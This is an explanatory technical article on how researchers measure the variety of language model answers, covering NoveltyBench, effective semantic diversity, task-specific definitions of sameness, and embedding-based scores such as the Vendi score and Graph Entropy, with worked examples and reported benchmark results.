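*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-grams. A set with no repeated n-grams scores 1. *Self-BLEU* is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams, usually one to four words long, also occur in reference texts. It scores each answer using the others as references, then averages the results. Unlike with distinct-n, a low value means high diversity.

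Suppose a model gives these two metaphors for time:

- Time is a river that carries everything away.
- The years flow past like a great stream.

The second sentence paraphrases the first, so the two express only one idea. But they share only the word "a", so distinct-1 is 0.94, distinct-2 is 1 and Self-BLEU is 0. Replacing the second sentence with "Time is a thief that carries everything away" introduces a new metaphor, but it lowers distinct-1 to 0.56 and distinct-2 to 0.64, and raises Self-BLEU to 0.5. The repeated idea therefore scores as more varied than the new one on all three measures.

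Distinct-n also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024, later published in TACL), Guo, Shang and Clavel deal with this by taking 40,000 n-grams from every model. They measure lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity. The lexical score is the distinct-n ratio, averaged over runs of one, two and three words. For the syntactic score, a parser turns each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, and the score is the average difference between trees. The semantic score is the average distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

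In Guo and colleagues' data, lexical diversity was a poor guide to the other two levels. It had a correlation of 0.13 with syntactic diversity and −0.14 with semantic diversity, while the syntactic and semantic scores had a correlation of 0.55. When writing stories, instruction-tuned models used a richer vocabulary than their base models, but their grammar and meanings were less varied. A tester with only the lexical score would have concluded that instruction tuning made the stories more diverse.

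The benchmark covers six model families, at around seven billion parameters, and five tasks. On stories, every model's writing was less varied than human writing at all three levels. Over 99% of the models' sentence structures were within the human range, but the models' range covered only 35% to 75% of human structures. In everyday dialogue, the models beat the human reference on vocabulary and meaning, mainly because that reference was a set of simple scripted conversations for learners of English. Each model produced only one output per prompt, for 10,000 prompts per task. The scores therefore measure variety across prompts, and a model could score well while telling the same story every time someone repeats a request.

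### Would a second answer be any use?

Zhang and colleagues designed NoveltyBench for repeated requests. They call two answers *functionally equivalent* unless a person who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. By the same definition, the stories featuring Joe and Fido that the researcher wondered about are different if their plots really differ, even though they share character names.

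The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The authors wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices, facts with many correct answers, creative writing or opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out the requests that allow varied answers, and its labels matched human labels on 85 of 100 prompts that the authors checked.

For each prompt, the tester draws ten answers at temperature 1. A classifier then decides which are equivalent. The classifier is a small language model called DeBERTa. The authors labeled 1,100 pairs of answers as same or different, used 1,000 to train it, and kept 100 to test it. The program groups the answers greedily, starting a class with the first answer. It compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing class, adds it to the first class that matches, and starts a new class if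 none does. The number of classes among $k$ answers is called distinct<sub>k</sub>.

A second score, utility<sub>k</sub>, adds quality and a simple model of the user. After reading each answer, the user asks for another with probability $p$, the patience, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8. An answer from a class the user has already seen is worth nothing. Any other answer is worth its quality $u_i$, from 1 to 10, based on the output of a reward model, which is a model that predicts how much people would like an answer. The score is an average in which answer $i$ has the weight $w_i = p^{i-1}$, so later answers count for less:

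$$U_k = \frac{w_1 \, \text{new}_1 \, u_1 + \dots + w_k \, \text{new}_k \, u_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $\text{new}_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new class and 0 otherwise. With four metaphors and invented quality scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Quality | New class? | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 8 | Yes | 1 | 8 |
| River, reworded | 9 | No | 0.8 | 0 |
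| Thief | 6 | Yes | 0.64 | 3.84 |
| Weaver | 5 | Yes | 0.512 | 2.56 |

The contributions add up to 14.4 and the weights to 2.952, so the utility is 4.9. It would have been 7.3 if the second answer had been a new metaphor of the same quality. With a patience of zero, only the first answer counts, so the score is the same as in an ordinary single-answer evaluation.

With ten answers, the first three carry 55% of the weight, and a model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 out of 10. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports NoveltyBench scores with eight answers per prompt. The same model would score 2.4 there, so scores from different sample sizes are not comparable.

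### What errors and order do to the score

The paper reports the classifier's accuracy on the 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Even if 79% is right, the 95% interval on only 100 pairs runs from about 70% to 86%. The classifier was still the best option Zhang and colleagues tried, well ahead of BLEU and similar scores.

Errors on pairs add up, because grouping ten answers takes many comparisons. Suppose each comparison is wrong 21% of the time, independently of the others. Ten equivalent answers would then form 2.1 classes on average instead of one, and ten different answers would form 5.4 instead of ten. The real effect has to be milder, since the models' published averages run from 1.76 to 6.74, which is a wider range. The classifier is presumably much more reliable on near-identical answers than on borderline ones. But errors still raise low counts and lower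 high ones, so the benchmark probably understates the differences between models.

The count also depends on the order of the answers. A classifier might match a river with a flood and a flood with a fire, but not a river with a fire. If the flood comes last, the river and the fire have already started separate classes, so the count is two. In any other order, the count is one or two, depending on which member of the first class the program happens to pick to compare with the third answer.

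Utility depends on the order of the answers even when the grouping is perfect. Moving the reworded river to the end of the table raises the utility from 4.9 to 5.4, though there are still three classes. Independent draws are equally likely to come in any order, so order adds noise without favoring any model, and the noise largely averages out over 1,100 prompts.

### The scores from early 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested twenty models, all now old. Most of the large ones gave two or three distinct answers out of ten.

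| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models were usually more varied than larger ones from the same family, though Llama 3.1 405B did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which scored 2.49.

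For a human comparison, eight of the authors each answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five answers from GPT-4o were three versions of Silver Mist, one Luna Mist and one Luna Cascade. Overall, the authors' answers were more varied than most models' answers. A broader group would probably have been more varied still, since the authors all worked or studied at the same institution. But this compares eight people with one model, and nobody knows how varied one person's eight answers would have been.

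Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave more varied answers, roughly matching the authors' variety, when the tester kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. A system prompt asking for unique answers helped only slightly. A model that scores low on independent draws may therefore still be able to produce other answers, though it rarely does so unprompted.

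### Why quality has to count

Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of the twenty models, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Answers can vary simply because they are nonsense. Guo and colleagues tracked one model through training and found that its lexical diversity was exceptionally high at the very start, when it was producing random tokens.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only variety among acceptable answers, which they call *effective semantic diversity*. Their main test uses code, because a computer can run programs to check whether they are valid and whether they do the same thing. They took 108 programming problems and removed the goal, leaving only a description of the input, so that a model could write any function that takes that input. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program is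 valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs are the same if they return the same outputs on every test input, even if their code differs. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different valid behaviors divided by the number of programs. If 20 of 32 programs are valid and they show 12 different behaviors, the score is 12/32, or 0.375.

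This ratio has another form of the sample-size problem described in the previous section. The ten metaphors fall into five classes, which gives a ratio of 0.5. A thousand answers in the same five classes would give 0.005. Shypula and colleagues therefore also use the share of pairs that differ, which settles at a fixed value as the sample grows. For the metaphors, this share is 0.76 with ten answers and would be 0.68 with a thousand in the same proportions. But their version for code counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, while one that wrote 32 identical working programs would score zero. The pairwise score is safer when every program in the sample is valid.

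The comparison of training methods covers Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good replies, while preference tuning, which includes reinforcement learning here, uses ratings of outputs. On code, preference-tuned models used less varied wording and program structure than supervised ones, but scored higher on effective semantic diversity because more of their programs worked. A user who draws 32 programs therefore gets more distinct working ones from a preference-tuned model, even though its working programs contained more repeats when compared on their own.

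"Working" is a low bar, since a function that ignores its input and returns zero would pass. For stories there is no such test, so Shypula and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, rate each story's quality and the similarity of each pair in concept and theme. The score for a pair is the product of both qualities and the difference between the stories. Averaged over three styles of prompt, the scores for versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a scale of 0 to 100 were:

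| Version | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33 | 72 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57 | 59 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 27 | 19 |

The stories from the model trained with reinforcement learning were much better than the supervised model's but also much more alike, and the two changes cancel out. The paper reports a significant advantage for preference-tuned models on stories, but its raw scores for the Llama 3.1 models look more like a tie. The result also depends heavily on the formula, which includes quality twice, so doubling quality makes up for losing three quarters of the difference between stories. Someone who cares more about variety could reasonably give it more weight and rank the models the other way round.

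### Coverage and the choice of model

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *diversity coverage*, a metric that combines quality and variety without modeling a user's patience. It is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the total for an ideal set in which every answer is different and perfect. For the four metaphors, it is (8 + 6 + 5)/40, or 47.5%. With this metric, order affects only which member of a class is counted. If the reworded river had come first, its quality of 9 would have replaced the 8.

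Liu and colleagues sample differently from NoveltyBench. They ask a model to list all the answers it can think of, and repeat the request until they have 50. Each answer in a list depends on the ones before it, so the results show how much a model can list when asked but are weak evidence of the frequencies in its output distribution.

Recent NoveltyBench scores are scarce. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which compiles scores from several creativity benchmarks, has none for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues did test some newer models on 200 of the WildChat prompts, with the same classifier and reward model, though these are no longer their makers' latest either:

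| Model | Distinct answers in 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 2.4 | 9.7% |

Dividing the second column by five would not give a NoveltyBench score, because the answers were sampled differently. This difference affects how models rank. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers of the twenty models in NoveltyBench, but here it has fewer than any of the newer commercial models.

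Among the 18 open models in the study, OLMo 2 1B had the highest average coverage, but different models were best for different prompts. Choosing the best model for each prompt would raise coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%. Part of this gain is luck, because picking the highest of 18 noisy scores favors models that happened to do well on that draw.

To capture some of the gain in practice, Liu and colleagues trained a *router*, a program that chooses which model should answer a prompt. For each model, a small classifier uses the model's internal representation of the prompt to predict whether that model will be the best. The router then sends the prompt to the model with the highest prediction. It reached 26.3%, a little over a quarter of the way from the best single model to the ideal choice. On the 92 prompts they kept from the NoveltyBench set written by its creators, which were not in the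 router's training data, its advantage of 0.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. A version that used the same general-purpose text encoder for every model had a significant advantage of 2.1 points on those prompts.

When Liu and colleagues trained a router on requests for one answer at a time and then used it for full lists, coverage was 14.4%, worse than choosing a model at random. The router had therefore not learned which model is most varied in general. Lists gave higher coverage than single answers, but the average answer was worse, and quality declined further down the list.

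### Sameness depends on the task

NoveltyBench applies one classifier to every kind of prompt. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that what counts as a different answer varies from task to task, and they define it separately for eight types:

| Type of task | Example | What makes answers different |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing: answers should agree |
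| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | Another outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
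| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as genre or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another point of view |

Two solutions to the divisor problem should reach the same number, so comparing only final answers would miss the differences in method that help a student. Comparing wording would count one method as two different solutions if it were phrased in two ways.

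To test the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as same or different. Half the people saw the definition for the task type, and the other half judged only whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions mostly match how people judge without them. The table shows how well automatic measures matched the judgments of the group without definitions.

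| Measure | All tasks | Many correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Language models given the definitions | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

The NoveltyBench classifier did worst on "name one" questions, where deciding whether two answers are the same should be easy. Its scores on factual prompts may therefore be unreliable, though each task type had only 15 pairs. Liu and colleagues checked the same classifier on 100 new pairs of open-ended answers and found it 88% accurate. The first test also favored the language models that were given definitions, because some of the pairs came from prompts that had asked GPT-4o for the kind of difference in the definition, and the judges were told each prompt's correct task type.

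The definitions also affect attempts to increase variety. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for different responses led models to give about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong. Instructions tailored to the task kept GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to a single answer. On mathematics problems, general requests did not produce different methods, while tailored instructions produced two or three in five attempts.

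Jain and colleagues also found a large trade-off between variety and quality when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by reward-model scores, but almost none when they used task-specific definitions of variety and graded quality with checklists. Part of that difference may arise because the checklists' five-point scale is too coarse to register small losses of quality. Using the taxonomy at scale also requires a program to sort prompts by type. Commercial models assigned about 85% of prompts to the right type, and open-weight models only about half.

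## Scoring variety with embeddings

Sorting answers into meaning classes requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair, and the equivalence classifiers that make those decisions are often wrong. Embeddings avoid the decision by giving each pair a degree of similarity, so "river" can be closer to "flood" than to "thief". The resulting number is hard to interpret.

### Texts as arrows

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small embedding model called MiniLM turns any sentence into 384 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with 384 dimensions.

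*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for those at a right angle and −1 for those that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. If embeddings had only two numbers, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity.

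The embedding model determines which differences count. In a paper on their software toolkit, *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained on meaning, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. With one trained on writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for language models. A tester who ran only the first comparison would have missed how uniform the language models' style was.

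### Averaging the distances

*Mean pairwise distance* is the average distance over all pairs of answers:

$$\mathrm{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Ecologists use a close relative, *Rao's quadratic entropy*. As *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (2026) explains, it is the expected dissimilarity of two individuals drawn at random with replacement, so the same individual can come up twice. For classes with shares $p_i$ it is

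$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j p_i p_j d_{ij}$$

For $n$ separate answers, Rao's entropy $Q$ is $(n-1)/n$ times the mean pairwise distance. If the ten metaphors for time have distance 0 within a class and 1 between classes, the mean pairwise distance is 0.76, the share of differing pairs from the previous section. Rao's entropy is then 0.68, the probability that two answers drawn with replacement belong to different classes. Graded distances also reflect how different the classes are, which class shares leave out. A set split evenly between rivers and streams has the same shares as one split evenly between rivers and thieves, but a lower Rao's entropy.

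Scores that average pairwise dissimilarity have a ceiling, so they hardly rise once a set is already varied. If all classes are equally common and completely dissimilar, Rao's entropy is 0.5 for two classes, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Going from four classes to eight adds four new ideas but raises the score by only 0.125.

The average distance between outputs can also be high for a set full of repeats. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed sixteen points in a square. The average distance between points was 0.91 with four identical points in each corner and 0.71 with the points spread over the whole square. A model that rotates among four extreme answers could score higher than one that never repeats an answer.

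### From species counts to the Vendi score

The effective number from the first section belongs to a family that the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. The *Hill number* of order $q$ is

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

where orders 1 and infinity are limits of the formula. Leinster's textbook *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes $q$ as a control on sensitivity to rare species: the higher the order, the less they matter. For the ten metaphors, the family looks like this:

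| Order | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of classes | 5 |
| 1 | Exponential of the entropy | 3.9 |
| 2 | One divided by the chance that two random answers share a class | 3.1 |
| Infinity | One divided by the largest share | 2.0 |

All of these need class shares. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, found a way to do without them. Put the similarities of all pairs of answers into a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns and ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by $n$. Then calculate the *eigenvalues* $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

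$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

If every arrow has a length of one, the first eigenvalue of this table is the arrows' average squared length along the axis where that average is largest. The second is the largest such average along any axis at a right angle to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, so they can replace the class shares in the entropy formula.

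The Vendi score is the *effective rank* of $K$, a quantity engineers had already named. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions. Its effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of its singular values, after they are scaled to add up to one. The two measures match because the singular values of a similarity table like $K$ are the same as its eigenvalues.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, proved that the nonzero eigenvalues equal the class shares when every similarity is either 0 or 1. In that case the Vendi score is exactly the Hill number of order 1, so for the metaphors it would again be 3.9. Putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula gives a Vendi score for every other order. According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a set with a score of $v$ is as diverse as a set of $v$ completely dissimilar items.

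### Three texts

Suppose two texts are identical and a third has a similarity of 0 to both. Two of the three embeddings then lie along one axis and the third lies along another, so the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. Their entropy is 0.64 nats, which gives a Vendi score of 1.89. The score is below 2 because one text appears twice and the other only once.

Now suppose that the third text has a similarity of 0.7 to the other two. Different answers to one prompt are often this similar because they share a subject. A single axis between the arrows then captures most of their length. The eigenvalues become 0.87 and 0.13, and the score drops to 1.47, although the set still contains two ideas in the same proportions.

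| Three texts | Mean pairwise distance | Rao's entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, third at similarity 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.89 |
| Two identical, third at similarity 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| All different, similarity 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.89 |
| All different, similarity 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.00 |

Three different ideas about one subject get the same Vendi score, 1.89 to two decimals, as two unrelated ideas with one repeated, so a reader can't infer the number of ideas from the score. The effect grows with the sample. Ten different ideas with similarities of 0.7 score only 3.2. If the five classes of metaphor were that similar to one another, and the answers within each class were identical, the score would fall from 3.9 to 2.1. A reader who took 2.1 as the number of metaphors would be badly wrong, but could put it in context by comparing it with the 3.2 that ten distinct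 ideas would score.

The choice of similarity can also push scores up. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions for the same photograph, using a similarity based on shared n-grams instead of embeddings. Captions by five people averaged 4.88, close to the maximum. Captions from beam search, a decoding method that keeps several high-probability continuations at each step, scored about three. The human captions in each set described the same picture, so much of the 4.88 must reflect differences in wording. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can score highly, and they recommend reporting a quality measure alongside the score.

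The Vendi score's advantage over average dissimilarity is clearest when a set contains clusters of similar items. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One program was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by Vendi score, because it had produced many exact duplicates among molecules that otherwise had little in common.

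### Other orders, other effective numbers

*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) shows that a Vendi score of order 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues. This count is of little use for text, because answers that differ by a word have slightly different embeddings and each usually adds another nonzero eigenvalue. The score of order 2 is one divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It also equals $n^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared similarities, so a program can calculate it without finding the eigenvalues.

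Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these orders are sensitive to rare items, and order infinity for detecting duplicates. That advice comes from work on image generators. In their toy examples, low-order scores also tended to rise when items within a class varied slightly, so a language model could score higher by rewording the same answer.

Two effective numbers of order 2 can disagree. Mironov and Prokhorenkova list a family of measures that Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed for populations of several species. Its order-2 member, $1/(1-Q)$, converts Rao's entropy $Q$ into an effective number. For two identical texts and a third at similarity 0.7 to both, this measure is 1.15, while the order-2 Vendi score is 1.29. The order-2 Vendi score is higher because it squares the similarities, so 0.7 counts as only 0.49. A paper that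 reports an "effective number" from embeddings therefore needs to name the formula, the order and the embedding model.

### Small samples and odd behavior

The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of answers. The entropy it is computed from is also too low on average in small samples, for the same reason that the plug-in entropy is. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many answers. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that the scores converge with fewer than 10,000 samples when the similarity function corresponds to a limited number of dimensions, as cosine similarity between embeddings does. The scores did not converge with a Gaussian similarity function, which corresponds to infinitely many dimensions.

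A Vendi score can have a wide uncertainty interval when the sample is of moderate size. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an order-2 score of 12.0 for 73 website designs, with a 95% interval from 9.1 to 15.0. The study did not estimate this uncertainty with the ordinary bootstrap, because resampling the data with replacement creates duplicates, which lower the score.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for such scores on sets of a fixed size. Increasing any distance must raise the score (monotonicity), replacing an item with a copy of another must lower it (uniqueness), and tiny changes in distance must not make it jump (continuity). None of the existing measures they examined met all three. Average distance fails uniqueness, as the points in the corners of the square show, and the Vendi score fails both monotonicity and uniqueness.

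In one example for monotonicity, moving a point on a circle away from two others lowered the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. The point was already more than 90 degrees from the farther of the two. The score is computed from eigenvalues, which treat opposite directions along an axis as the same, so moving the point further away brought it closer to the axis through that farther point.

Embeddings of answers to one prompt rarely point in opposite directions, but the problem can arise even when none do. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a Gaussian similarity, which is always positive. With two of the distances among three points fixed at 1, increasing the third from 1.76 to 1.99 lowered the Vendi score from 2.294 to 2.288. A drop that small matters little for comparing two models, but it matters more when training a model to maximize the score.

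Ban and colleagues propose a measure that meets all three requirements for points in ordinary space. It places a hill of volume one over every point and takes the volume that the hills cover together. Identical points share a hill, and distant points add nearly one each. For two points at distance $r$, the result is

$$1 + \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the hills. The tester has to choose $\sigma$, and the choice matters a great deal. Two identical texts and a third at similarity 0.7 score 1.36 with $\sigma = 1$ and 1.97 with $\sigma = 0.1$. The formula behaves better than the Vendi score, but it still can't say how far apart two answers must be to count as two ideas. Ban and colleagues tested it on constructed points and image embeddings and do not claim that it is the better measure for any particular application.

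### Testing 21 measures on known differences

A set can be more diverse in at least three ways, which the policy researcher Andy Stirling distinguished in 2007. *Variety* is the number of categories in the set, so adding a sixth kind of metaphor increases it. *Balance* is how evenly the items are spread across the categories, so replacing some of the rivers with loans improves it. *Disparity* is how different the categories are from one another, so replacing the thief with something less like the other metaphors increases it.

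*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test which of these the common measures detect. It sorts 21 measures into four families. Distance-based measures summarize the distances between pairs of points. Geometry-based measures describe the shape of the cloud of points, such as its volume. Distribution-based measures, including the Vendi score, mostly apply entropy or a similar calculation to the whole set. Graph-based measures first connect the points in a network.

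For each component, Su and colleagues made a series of five datasets in which only that component changes. Every dataset has 10,000 items.

| Component | What changes over the five levels | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Categories: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | Ten broader groups, equal shares |
| Balance | From equal shares to one category with half of the items | 50 categories in ten groups |
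| Disparity | Broader groups that the categories come from: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 50 categories, equal shares |

The test used two series of five datasets, one simulated and one taken from English Wikipedia. The simulated datasets are random points around category centers, which themselves lie around the centers of broader groups. The Wikipedia datasets are sentences embedded with MiniLM, with topics as categories and wider domains as groups. Each measure is scored by the rank correlation between its values and the true order of the five datasets, averaged over five random versions of each series. Scores range from −1, if the measure always reverses the order, to 1, if it always gets the order right.

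Su and colleagues found no measure that isolated a single component on either kind of data. To qualify, a measure needed a correlation of at least 0.9 with one component and between −0.2 and 0.2 with each of the other two. So you can't tell from a higher score alone whether a set gained new categories, a more even spread or categories that are further apart.

On the simulated data, six measures reached 0.9 on every component with little variation between versions. On Wikipedia, none did. One geometry-based measure, Log-Determinant, fell from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity. The best member of each family on Wikipedia was:

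| Measure | Family | Based on | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | Graph | How evenly each item's distances are spread | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | Geometry | Squared distances to the centers of 200 clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance | Distance | Average distance to the nearest neighbor | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Distribution | Entropy of the eigenvalues | 0.77 |

Mean pairwise distance, the measure researchers use most, was one of the six that did well on simulated data. On Wikipedia its average correlation was about half as high, and Su and colleagues advise against it. They recommend Graph Entropy as the best single choice, followed by the Vendi score, which takes about a fortieth of the computing time on a set of this size.

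These rankings depend on the embedding model. Graph Entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model. Another graph-based measure, the total length of the shortest network that connects all the points, averaged 0.70 on disparity over three embedding models, versus 0.61 for Graph Entropy. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM but reasonable on both with Qwen3. The advice to always avoid it is therefore too strong, though it was not the best choice with any of the embedding models.

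Mislabeled sentences may explain some of the weaker results on Wikipedia. One of the researchers read 750 sentences and judged that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. One sentence in the "Prisons" topic described where the inventor of a metal detector had studied. The share of such sentences showed no significant trend across the levels, so the mislabeling probably lowered the correlations without favoring any level.

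### How Graph Entropy works

Graph Entropy starts from the distances between one answer and all the others. Dividing each distance by their total gives shares that add up to one:

$$f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_k d_{ik}}$$

The entropy of these shares is highest when the answer is equally far from all the others. Adding up the entropies of all the answers gives the score:

$$\mathrm{GE} = -\sum_i \sum_j f_{ij} \ln f_{ij}$$

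If two of three texts are identical and the third differs, each identical text is at distance zero from the other, so its total distance comes entirely from the third text and its entropy is zero. The third text is equally far from both, so its entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Graph Entropy is therefore 0.69, whether the third text has a similarity of 0 or 0.7 to the others. Dividing by the total removes the overall scale, so a shared subject that shrinks all distances in the same proportion doesn't affect the score.

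This is also a serious weakness when judging a model's answers. Three texts that are equally far from one another score 2.08, the maximum for three, even if they are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.99. Ten equally spaced paraphrases of "time is a river" would score 22.0, the same as ten unrelated metaphors. The five classes of metaphor, with identical answers within each class, would score only 18.8, so a model that only rewords one idea could outscore a model with five ideas.

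The values are also hard to read. In their toolkit paper, Su and colleagues scored sets of 1,000 short texts drawn from one to four kinds of source:

| Sources | Vendi score | Graph Entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 6,898.4 | 0.812 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 137.6 | 6,897.5 | 0.917 |
| The same and GitHub | 178.8 | 6,900.9 | 0.941 |
| The same and YouTube | 202.7 | 6,902.2 | 0.952 |

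The Vendi score more than doubles from the first row to the last. Graph Entropy rises by less than 0.1% over the same rows, and falls slightly from the first row to the second. Its highest possible value for 1,000 items is about 6,906.8, and even the news texts alone come close to that. Because Graph Entropy adds up one entropy per item, its values aren't comparable between sets of different sizes.

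### From encyclopedia sentences to model answers

EmbDivBench scores measures only on how well they order the five datasets. A measure that rises by a millionth at every level gets the same correlation as one that doubles, so a correlation of 0.88 doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to notice. With 10,000 items, random variation is small, and even a tiny difference in Graph Entropy can be reliable. Scores from ten or fifty answers per prompt are much noisier, and EmbDivBench did not test whether any measure orders the datasets correctly at that size.

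The items are also single sentences of 100 to 300 characters. Su and colleagues leave open whether the measures rank longer texts, such as stories or essays, in the same way.

The kind of difference being measured matters most. Even the narrowest dataset in the benchmark covers ten topics from ten domains, whereas answers to one prompt are usually all about one topic, and the tester wants to know whether they contain one idea or several. A measure that is good at telling ten fields of knowledge from twenty may still be poor at telling ten answers that all use a river metaphor from a set that uses five different metaphors. The study by Jain and colleagues in the previous section is smaller but closer to this use, and it found that embedding distance matched people's judgments less well than language models with task-specific definitions did.

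A tester who still wants the speed of embeddings can calibrate the scores for each prompt with two reference sets, one of ten paraphrases of a single answer and one of ten answers that people agree are different. Scoring both sets with the same formula and embedding model used for the language model's ten answers shows roughly what scores to expect for one idea and for ten. If the two sets get similar scores, as equally spaced paraphrases and metaphors would with Graph Entropy, the measure can't be used to tell rewording from different ideas for that prompt.

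## Reading breadth from token probabilities

Measuring breadth with meaning classes or embeddings requires several finished answers to compare. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can instead measure how widely the model spread probability across possible next tokens at each step. Even a single answer then gives some information about the alternatives the model didn't choose.

### Three numbers from the logits

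*Next-token entropy* is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token. For the four continuations of "Time is a" in the first section, it is 1.14 nats at temperature 1, which corresponds to an effective number of 3.1 words. *LP-SFT* (2026) cites evidence that these entropies cluster near ln 1, ln 2 and ln 3 in real models, the values for one, two and three equally likely tokens.

The *log-probability* of a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Its negative is the answer's surprise. A 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 21 nats.

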